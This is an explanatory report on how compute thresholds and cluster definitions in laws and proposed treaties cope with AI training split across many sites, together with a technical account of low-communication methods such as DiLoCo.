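# Overseeing AI training spread across many small or distant computers

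## What compute thresholds measure and how training can be spread out

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing hardware needed to build it. Its main legal tool is the compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a developer, or the owner of a set of machines, takes on duties such as notifying a regulator or testing a model for dangerous abilities. Run thresholds apply to all the arithmetic that goes into one model, wherever the work happens, while cluster thresholds apply to the capacity of a set of connected machines. Rahman points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that proposals of both kinds often assume the most advanced training needs large clusters that an inspector can find. Fragmented training, which is any training run spread over several sites, accounts or owners, puts that assumption in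 doubt because a very large run need not take place in one very large building.

### Counting the arithmetic

Compute thresholds are stated in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. An NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, can perform up to 312 trillion FLOP/s. A week of continuous work at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, in an example from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The A100's successor, the H100, reaches about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and policy papers often state the combined capacity of different chips in H100-equivalents.

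A language model consists of parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers that together determine its output. In training, the computer works through text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass about twice as many. That makes six operations for every parameter and every token, which gives the standard estimate:

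C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Volunteers trained the model Covenant-72B over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, so C is 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²), or roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times as much.

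The formula ignores some work, such as the extra arithmetic that long texts require, and for models that use only part of their network at a time, N should count only the active parameters. It is still a good approximation. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service that shares its title with Heim and Koessler's paper. The short formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below the detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵.

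A second method estimates compute from the hardware used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. For one model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, at an assumed utilisation of 50%, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Across 23 models for which both calculations were possible, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is tolerable when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

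Neither formula includes location. A thousand chips produce the same total in one hall as in fifty towns if they run equally well for equally long, so spreading out a training run does not exempt the model from a run threshold. It does make the regulator less likely to find out about the run. A cluster threshold is easier to avoid because it measures speed, and a cluster below it can in principle still pass any run threshold if it runs for long enough. However, Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a leading run at two to four months and think runs of more than a year are unlikely.

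Running a finished model (inference) takes only the forward pass, or about 2 × N operations per token for a model with N parameters. One copy may need no more than a few dozen chips, but popular models serve millions of people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) collects estimates that most AI computing goes into running models rather than training them. The same chips can do both, so a building full of them may not be used for training at all.

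The boundary between training and inference is also less clear than it was. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task, which is inference, and then learns from the successful ones. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. This kind of work is easier to spread across distant computers because they can generate attempts without constantly communicating.

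### Compute as a proxy for capability

Regulators count compute because it roughly predicts what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting text shrink at a steady, predictable rate as training compute grows, a pattern known as scaling laws. Heim and Koessler reason that compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

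Supporters of compute thresholds defend them as a simple first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. A developer who cuts compute to escape a rule will generally end up with a weaker model, whereas one who tunes a model to score badly on a particular test may not. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also exempts small firms and university groups.

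Compute has since become a less reliable guide to capability. Erben and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent around 20% of the compute for its R1 model after the main training run, and that the model's reasoning improved far more than that share would suggest. They also cite a model of 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% extra compute. A model under the threshold can therefore be good at something that matters. This weakens every compute threshold, whether training happens in one place or many, and is a reason to use the threshold to decide which models to examine more closely rather than as a final judgment on them.

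### Why training usually stays in one building

The simplest way to share a training run among many machines is data parallelism. In outline it works like this:

1. Each machine, or group of machines, receives an identical copy of the model.
2. Each copy processes its own portion of the current batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list that gives for every parameter the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the error.
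3. The machines exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every copy applies the same averaged adjustment, so that all the copies are identical again, and the next batch begins.

The third step is slow over ordinary internet connections because a gradient is as long as the model itself and must be exchanged with every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 updates to train. Over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 million bits per second, one exchange would take roughly eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years. The network ports on a single rack of NVIDIA's GB200 servers together carry 28.8 trillion bits per second, enough to complete one exchange in about a second and a half.

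Inside a data centre, developers also split the model across chips, because a large model does not fit on one, and the parts must constantly exchange intermediate results. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating one another several times a second. Rahman adds two practical reasons for keeping chips together, which are that technicians can repair everything in one place and that chips sharing memory recover more easily when one fails.

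Developers can spread training beyond a single building in two ways. A rich company can lay dedicated fibre between its sites and keep exchanging gradients at every step. Others can use low-communication methods, which exchange updates less often and reduce traffic by a factor of up to 500, making it feasible to train over ordinary internet connections.

### Detecting, withholding and counting chips

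The need for fast links did much to make compute attractive to regulators, because it pushed developers towards installations that are hard to miss. Sastry and colleagues point to three properties of compute itself, and to the fact that very few companies can make the chips.

Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the halls that house such clusters can cover several football fields. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database, tracks the largest of them using satellite images and building permits. Compute is also excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it. While one person is using a chip, nobody else can use that capacity, and whoever has the chip can disconnect a user. A published algorithm, by contrast, cannot be recalled, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the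 RSA encryption method. Finally, compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.

Of these properties, fragmentation weakens detection most, as Sastry and colleagues conceded in a footnote. It weakens counting and withholding less, because a run spread over a hundred places needs at least as many chips as a run in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) stress this point in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* and expect controls on chip exports to remain useful.

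Mueller, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites as the strongest sceptic in the literature, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. That seems too strong while advanced training depends on specialised chips from a handful of makers. His argument would be stronger if ordinary consumer hardware became good enough for such training.

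### Distributed and decentralised training

Writers use the terms "distributed training" and "decentralised training" loosely. "Distributed training" once meant any training on more than one chip, which is now how every large model is trained. Kryś, Sharma and Egan propose narrower definitions. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates training across several distant sites, and they give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. Decentralised training uses computers that many parties contribute, with no central body in charge. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters that the start-up Prime Intellect trained with outside contributors. Both kinds of training use the same algorithms, but only distributed training has a coordinating organisation that a regulator can summon.

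Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* uses "decentralized" for single companies linking their own data centres, which the terms above would class as distributed training. Decentralisation also comes in degrees. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training system worked fully without a centre by mid-2025. Covenant-72B let anyone join without approval, but a validator scored each contribution and chose which ones to use, and participants passed their updates through one company's storage service. An authority could at least question the validator's operator and the storage company.

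### Four cases

The least secretive way to split up a training run is for a known company to spread it across several of its own data centres. Companies do this to get enough electricity. Few places can supply several gigawatts to one customer, and in the United States requests to connect 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Google has split the training of a Gemini model across neighbouring buildings, and NVIDIA has tested a run between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI describes a much larger design, in which 23 sites along 4,800 km of fibre would draw 10 gigawatts in total, enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Even the smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, too much to go unnoticed. The regulator would still have to establish that the sites were training the same model,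 and could start by asking the company.

A customer who splits a run across cloud accounts is harder to detect, even though the chips sit in well-known data centres, because each provider knows only its own share of the work. The customer may have an innocent reason, such as a shortage of capacity at any single provider. The customer may also be trying to evade a threshold, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to keep each below the amount that a bank must report. They are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it. Money and the supply of rentable chips limit the size of such a run, but money is not much of an obstacle at the lower thresholds. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, assuming a rental rate they admit is optimistic.

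People who build open volunteer networks want to use idle machines, including consumer graphics cards, and to reduce a few large companies' control over AI. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) notes that compute governance works because compute is concentrated, and presents a training protocol that "attacks this bottleneck directly". These projects are easy to find, since they recruit in public and often publish their models, but they have no owner who could be ordered to stop. Their training runs have been small so far. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the largest at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the biggest commercial runs of the time. The Covenant-72B figure falls within that range.

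How large these networks could grow depends on who joins. Folding@home, a project that borrowed home computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if sustained for 100 days. That figure overstates what a volunteer network could do in training, because training makes different demands on a machine than protein simulation does. Participants in Covenant-72B were each expected to bring at least eight NVIDIA B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. No one has yet trained a model on a network of ordinary gaming cards at that scale.

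The hardest case for an inspector is an organisation that runs many small sites and declares none of them. Like the company with several data centres, it has one owner and one plan, but it wants to avoid oversight, so it has no reason to answer questions or announce results. No cloud provider holds a customer record, and each site may fall below the cluster threshold. The evidence on scale comes from modelling. Rahman estimates that a well-funded developer could exceed existing run thresholds in this way, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. Even a remote possibility of this matters to a treaty because, as *The Closing Window* (2026) explains, a limit on training restrains dangerous models only if such models need large, monitored clusters and anything trainable below the limit is harmless. Hidden sites would defeat the first condition even if the limit were set at the right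 level.

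## Writing a rule that covers fragmented training

A law on AI training can fail on a fragmented run because its wording does not cover the run (a problem of scope) or because the regulator cannot discover the run or prove a breach (a problem of enforceability). Run thresholds are mostly hard to enforce. They cover a run however many sites share the work, but the regulator normally learns the total compute from the developer. A cluster threshold is easier to enforce because an inspector can count the chips in a building, but whether it covers fifty small linked buildings depends on how the law defines a cluster.

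### Run thresholds in current law

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for the cumulative compute used to train a general-purpose model. Under one of the Act's recitals, the total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so a developer cannot treat these stages as separate runs. The article sets no conditions on where the chips are, how they are networked or who owns them. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable, which would help if it found a strong model but could not establish how much compute went into it.

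California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The law applies to anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ FLOP. Illinois has become the third state with a law on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

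A company that trains one model in five data centres must therefore add up the compute from all five, and so must a customer who rents from five cloud providers. The rule is less clear for decentralised training. If a larger run were organised like Covenant-72B, the validator's operator and the participants who supplied the chips could both be said to have trained the model, and a court might have to decide which of them was the developer.

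These laws depend heavily on what developers disclose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would also have placed them on compute providers. Neither law requires a cloud company to tell the state that a customer's rented computing has passed 10²⁶ FLOP. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a system in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. That can work for a known company with several data centres, but it gives the state little to check if a developer has never come forward.

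California may soon look more closely at the companies it knows about. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) includes recommendations for independent testing at every stage of training and baseline standards for all AI companies. An independent examiner with access to a company's records could see that jobs at several sites belonged to one model, but an organisation that had declared none of its sites would not have an examiner.

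### How the 2023 executive order defined a cluster

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds for both training runs and computing clusters. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

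The order's interim definition of a cluster had three conditions, and a set of machines had to meet all of them:

- The machines were physically co-located in a single data centre.
- Data-centre networking of over 100 Gbit/s connected them, directly or through one another.
- Their theoretical maximum capacity was 10²⁰ operations per second.

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. It kept the capacity figure but raised the networking figure to 300 Gbit/s, the number Rahman cites. The higher figure narrows the definition, because slower networks no longer count.

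A rule that requires every condition at once leaves out fragmented training. Suppose a company trained one model on 60,000 H100s at each of two sites. Together the sites could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is above the capacity threshold, but neither would reach it alone, and the co-location condition would prevent the regulator from adding them together. The company would still have had to report the training run if it passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

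The capacity figure was also too high to support the run threshold, even for training in one building. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the 10²⁰ limit would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. A cluster a quarter the size would take less than four months, which is within the usual length of a leading run. A developer could therefore have crossed the run threshold in a building that nobody had to report, leaving the government to rely on the developer's own account of the run.

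None of the laws now in force has a cluster threshold, as the table shows.

| Rule | Run threshold | Cluster threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s in one data centre, networked at over 100 Gbit/s | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, networked at over 300 Gbit/s | Never made final |
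| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ FLOP, cumulative | None | In application since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later training | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |

### The dispute over a federal line at 10²⁵ FLOP

In the United States, the argument in late 2026 was about how low a run threshold should be. It began in October when Politico obtained a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would class models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers and their models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic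 Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates complained this limit would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised changes.

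Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly for legislation in a letter on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the risks of AI depend on how developers build it and that progress must slow enough for them to build it safely. He wants federal law to require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in AI companies, to limit how far AI can take over its own development, and to control the pace of the most advanced work. Only legislation would bind every developer, including those that would not adopt these measures voluntarily.

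David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover the wrong companies. In a post on X on 17 October, which 24/7 Wall St. reproduces in part, he accepted that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on the day of Amodei's letter. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller rivals. The article puts leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

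Sacks has a point about growth, because a fixed threshold covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper. His objection is weaker against a law whose coverage also depends on a developer's size, such as SB 53 with its revenue test.

The choice between a threshold of 10²⁵ and one of 10²⁶ matters a good deal for fragmented training. Rahman estimates that secretly reaching 10²⁵ would take about $31 million of hardware, and reaching 10²⁶ about $3.8 billion. A law that starts at 10²⁶ therefore leaves out most of the fragmented runs that anyone is likely to be able to afford. Lowering the threshold would cover more of these runs but would not help the regulator find them.

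SB 27, a California bill introduced in early December, combines the lower figure with a spending test. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill's limits would apply to developers that had spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and had trained at least one model above 10²⁵ FLOP. These developers could devote only a set share of their compute to that research. Start-ups would be exempt, which meets much of Sacks's objection. A large company could not escape the limits by splitting up its training, because the spending test applies to the whole company. However, a hidden project costing tens of millions of dollars would fall far below the spending threshold, so SB 27 is better suited to restraining large, known companies than to catching small, secret projects.

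Congress could still override state rules of this kind. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would set aside state laws on AI model development for three years, but that nobody has formally introduced it. A revised FRONTIER Act was also under discussion in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes that act as a federal floor.

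### The strictest proposal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted much tighter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban on further training of an existing model would begin at 10²³ FLOP.

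Scher and colleagues chose low figures because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The ban would start a little below the compute used to train some capable models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It also closes some simpler gaps. Modern chips can work faster with less precise numbers, and a developer might claim that such operations should count for less. The draft therefore counts the total operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. Its definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, so the lower limit applies.

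Alongside these run thresholds, MIRI proposes a cluster threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Any larger set of chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would exceed the threshold, which is more than 6,000 times lower than the executive order's. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025.

The two kinds of threshold work together fairly well as long as each cluster works alone. A cluster at the limit, running at 40% utilisation, would need about five years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP. But it could reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so the rule requiring approval for medium-sized runs would still rely partly on honest declarations. The ban would also rely partly on them if many such clusters worked on the same model.

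MIRI anticipated fragmented training in its definition of a networked cluster. Machines count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have more than 25 Gbit/s of aggregate bandwidth between them, or are "networked to perform workloads together". The executive order required both co-location and fast networking, but under MIRI's definition either is enough, and machines with neither can still count as a cluster if they are networked to share work.

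MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why the treaty uses 25 Gbit/s. Links between AI servers are faster than this, but almost all internet connections outside data centres are slower, so ordinary people should not cross the threshold by accident. The drafters knew that someone might try to link small clusters, but most developers considered consumer internet connections too slow for training. Low-communication training methods have weakened that assumption. Rahman models training over 100 Mbit/s connections, 1/250 of the treaty's figure.

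Such a run would still be illegal because its machines perform a workload together, but the breach would be hard to prove. As the MIRI post puts it, "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". An inspector who found one small site would see chips below the registration limit, and the owner could deny any connection with other sites. To show a breach, the inspector would need evidence from the network, staff or the other sites.

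### Adding a memory limit

Rahman, who works at MIRI, proposes amending the definition so that a cluster needs registration if it exceeds either the existing compute limit or a new limit of 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Sixteen H100s have that much memory in total.

Memory matters because, in the simplest form of fragmented training, every node holds a complete copy of the model, along with the gradient and some records of earlier gradients. Rahman's configurations imply around 14 to 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A slow node can still train a large model given enough time, but only if the model fits in its memory.

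A limit on compute alone does not control memory, since some chips have much more memory than others of similar speed. Rahman found that a node could stay within 16 H100-equivalents of compute and still have about 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. He estimates that the amendment would cut the largest model that fits on one unregistered node from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

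The smaller model makes poorer use of a large compute budget. Research by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, known as the Chinchilla study, found that developers get the best model for a given amount of compute when they use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D shows what the memory limit does to this ratio at 10²⁵ FLOP:

- With 240 billion parameters, the compute is enough for about 7 trillion tokens, or 29 per parameter.
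- With 91 billion parameters, it is enough for about 18 trillion tokens, or 200 per parameter.

The smaller model would be trained on roughly ten times the recommended amount of text for its size. Much of this extra training, called overtraining, would bring little improvement. Developers often accept some overtraining because smaller models are cheaper to run, so a moderate amount is less of a handicap than the formula implies. The alternative is to divide each copy of the model among several nodes, which would then have to exchange intermediate results over the internet. Compressing those results enough to send them reduces the quality of training.

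Rahman estimates that the memory limit would force an evader to operate about five times as many nodes for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a secret 10²⁵ FLOP model by roughly 50%. The earlier MIRI post says that the change "nearly doubles the cost", but it refers to frontier-scale models in general, so the estimate for a specific model size is easier to interpret. Both figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies.

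A 50% increase in hardware costs would probably not stop a determined organisation, since one that could spend $31 million might well find $46 million. The extra nodes are a bigger obstacle, because the evader would need more premises and more technicians, any of whom might talk. Rahman rates the measure as only moderately effective and recommends it alongside chip registries and rewards for whistleblowers.

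The amendment also makes some breaches easier to prove. If an unregistered site has 4,000 GB of memory, the inspector can prove a violation by identifying and counting its chips, without showing that it has ever communicated with another site. For sites below both limits, the inspector still has to show that communication.

### Aggregation, control and ordinary users

A rule that covers fragmented training has to define when separate machines count as one cluster. A test based on location is the easiest to apply, but it is the least useful against training spread over many places. A test based on joint work covers the right activity, but the regulator has to know what the machines are doing. MIRI's approach of accepting any one of several tests seems better than the executive order's, because the inspector can use whichever test is easiest to prove and keep the broad one for cases where there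 is good evidence.

A cluster rule could also add together all the chips that share an owner. SB 53 already does this with revenue, counting a developer's together with that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls or that share an owner with it. If one owner had 40 sites with 15 H100-equivalents each, no site would exceed MIRI's limit, but under this rule the owner would have to register all 600. The regulator could prove a breach from purchase and company records without showing that the sites ever worked on the same model.

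A rule based on common ownership would also cover a university or hospital group whose scattered servers do unrelated work. A drafter could make this less likely by setting the limit for an owner's total holdings well above the limit for a single site. The rule would still miss volunteer networks, whose machines belong to unrelated people, and partners who kept their companies legally separate, so it would also need a test of whether the computers work together.

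That test could cover harmless projects. MIRI's wording is "workloads", which is not limited to AI training, and its definition of AI chips can include hardware designed for other purposes. A protein-simulation project like Folding@home might therefore count as a covered cluster if its volunteers supplied enough suitable chips. Limiting the clause to training would protect such projects, but inspectors would then have to find out what the machines were computing. Making whoever coordinates the network responsible for registering it would also help, since an individual volunteer may not know its total size.

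Rahman expects his memory limit to place little burden on ordinary users. Research workstations and single servers with eight H100s fall well below it, and he suggests registration would usually begin at 17 or more specialised chips. That is true of H100s but not of newer hardware. Nine of NVIDIA's GH200 chips, with up to 144 GB each, would exceed the memory limit while providing little more than half the permitted compute. Eight of the chips used in its GB200 racks would have 1,536 GB of memory and about 18 H100-equivalents of compute, so a business could exceed both limits by buying a single new server.

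How much this matters depends on what registration involves. A domestic law might require an online form and an annual update, while MIRI's treaty requires moving the chips to a monitored facility where inspectors initially have continuing physical access. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents is easier to defend under that kind of domestic law than under the treaty, and Rahman's description of the burden as low also fits the law better.

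Raising the limits as chips improve would spare small users, but better training methods are a reason to lower them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. To keep the same assurance about what an unregistered cluster could produce, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and less than one after three. The rule would eventually cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason their treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training.

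## How training works over ordinary internet connections

The estimate that a 671-billion-parameter model would take 5,000 years to train over 60 Mbit/s home connections assumes that each node sends and receives 32 bits per parameter at every step. Epoch AI also calculates that if each exchange can take at most ten minutes, a home connection can support a model of up to about 600 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

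In low-communication training, nodes exchange updates hundreds of times less often than in conventional training and use fewer bits for each update. In the newer methods, they also keep training during an exchange.

### Local SGD and DiLoCo

In ordinary data parallelism, the nodes exchange gradients at every step, which keeps their copies of the model in sync. In local SGD, each node trains its own copy for several steps, then all the nodes average their parameters and start again from the average. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model in small steps, each based on a random batch of data.) Researchers developed a similar method, federated averaging, for training on devices such as phones. In most of this earlier work, nodes exchanged updates at least every 20 steps, which is too often for a large model on a slow connection.

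Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, stretched the interval to 500 steps. The name is short for "distributed low-communication", and one round of the method goes like this:

1. Every node receives the same copy of the model, with parameters θ_old.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own share of the data for a set number of inner steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters, θ_m, from θ_old. The difference records how far its copy has moved and in what direction.
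4. The nodes average the differences across all M copies: Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ_old − θ_m).
5. An outer step uses Δ to update θ_old. Every node receives the result and begins the next round.

Local SGD moves the shared model by the average difference, Δ. DiLoCo treats Δ as a gradient and applies it with momentum, so a direction that the copies have followed for several rounds affects the shared model more than one that appears once.

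The main experiment trained a model of 150 million parameters on eight nodes. DiLoCo reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) of 15.02, against 15.30 for conventional training with the same amount of computing. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the largest model in the study had 400 million parameters, so the study on its own was weak evidence about large models.

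Longer intervals between exchanges let nodes spend more of their time training. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters, so an update at 8 bits per parameter is 80 gigabits and takes about 22 minutes to upload at 60 Mbit/s. Its nodes trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, completing 100 inner steps at roughly 23 seconds each. Counting only upload time at 60 Mbit/s, the nodes would spend 2% of their time training if they exchanged updates every step, 63% if they did so every 100 steps, and about 90% if they did so every 500. INTELLECT-1's actual exchanges took only 7 minutes, which implies connections closer to 200 Mbit/s than 60.

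### Smaller updates, sent in the background

DiLoCo cuts the total traffic, but the nodes still send an update for the whole model in one burst and then wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments and exchanges them in turn. With two fragments and an interval of 100 steps, the nodes would exchange the first fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, but the connection no longer has to carry the whole update at once. The nodes keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the combined version with their own when it arrives. They also round each number in the update to 4 bits.

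In a test with two copies of a billion-parameter model, conventional training exchanged 441 terabytes of data, while the streaming method exchanged 1.1 terabytes and had almost identical prediction error. The researchers estimate that over a 1 Gbit/s connection, the streaming method would shorten the run from 109 hours to 53 minutes.

These changes depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) applied the background sending without the fragments to a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Prediction error jumped at the merges, and training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and 500 with another. Multiplying the savings from separate papers may therefore overestimate what a network could train.

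Compression discards information. Rounding (quantisation) loses the fine detail of every number, and sparsification, which sends only the largest changes, loses the small ones. A common remedy is error feedback, in which each node stores what it did not send and adds it to the next update. Suppose a parameter should change by 0.3 in every round, but the compressed format rounds down to whole numbers. Without error feedback, the node would send zero every time and the parameter would never change. With it, the stored total reaches 1.2 in the fourth round, and the node sends 1 and keeps 0.2.

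How far an update can shrink seems to depend a good deal on how the method handles these remainders. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) presents SparseLoCo, which has built-in error feedback and was later used to train Covenant-72B. SparseLoCo combined sparsification with rounding to 2 bits and showed no measurable loss from the rounding. Ordinary DiLoCo with heavy sparsification did much worse, even with error feedback added. Google researchers who tried plain rounding in 2026 found that rounding to 4 bits raised prediction error by only 0.09%, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

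If the nodes training the 671-billion-parameter model exchanged data every 500 steps instead of every step, and used 4 bits per number instead of 32, traffic would fall by a factor of 4,000. Sending the data would take a little over one year instead of 5,000. Nobody has trained a model of that size this way, and every node would need about 10 terabytes of memory to hold its copy.

### Training without waiting for the slowest site

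Both of these versions of DiLoCo keep the nodes in lockstep, so one slow or broken site holds up all the rest. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed this restriction. Each site, which the team calls a learner, trains at its own speed and regularly reports its progress to a central program, the syncer. When a fragment is due for an exchange, the syncer does the following:

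1. It waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. The minimum can be as low as one.
2. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer so that more learners can take part.
3. It collects the fragment from those learners and combines their versions, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text.
4. It performs the outer step and sends the new fragment to every learner. A learner that was offline catches up when it returns.

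In a test that mixed two generations of Google's chips, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time when they ran in full lockstep. Letting the syncer proceed with a single learner removed the idle time, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Adding the short extra wait brought the score back up to 37.0%, and the chips were still never idle.

The team also simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips, each breaking down about once a year. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed chips and continue. The resulting 5-billion-parameter models scored about equally well on text.

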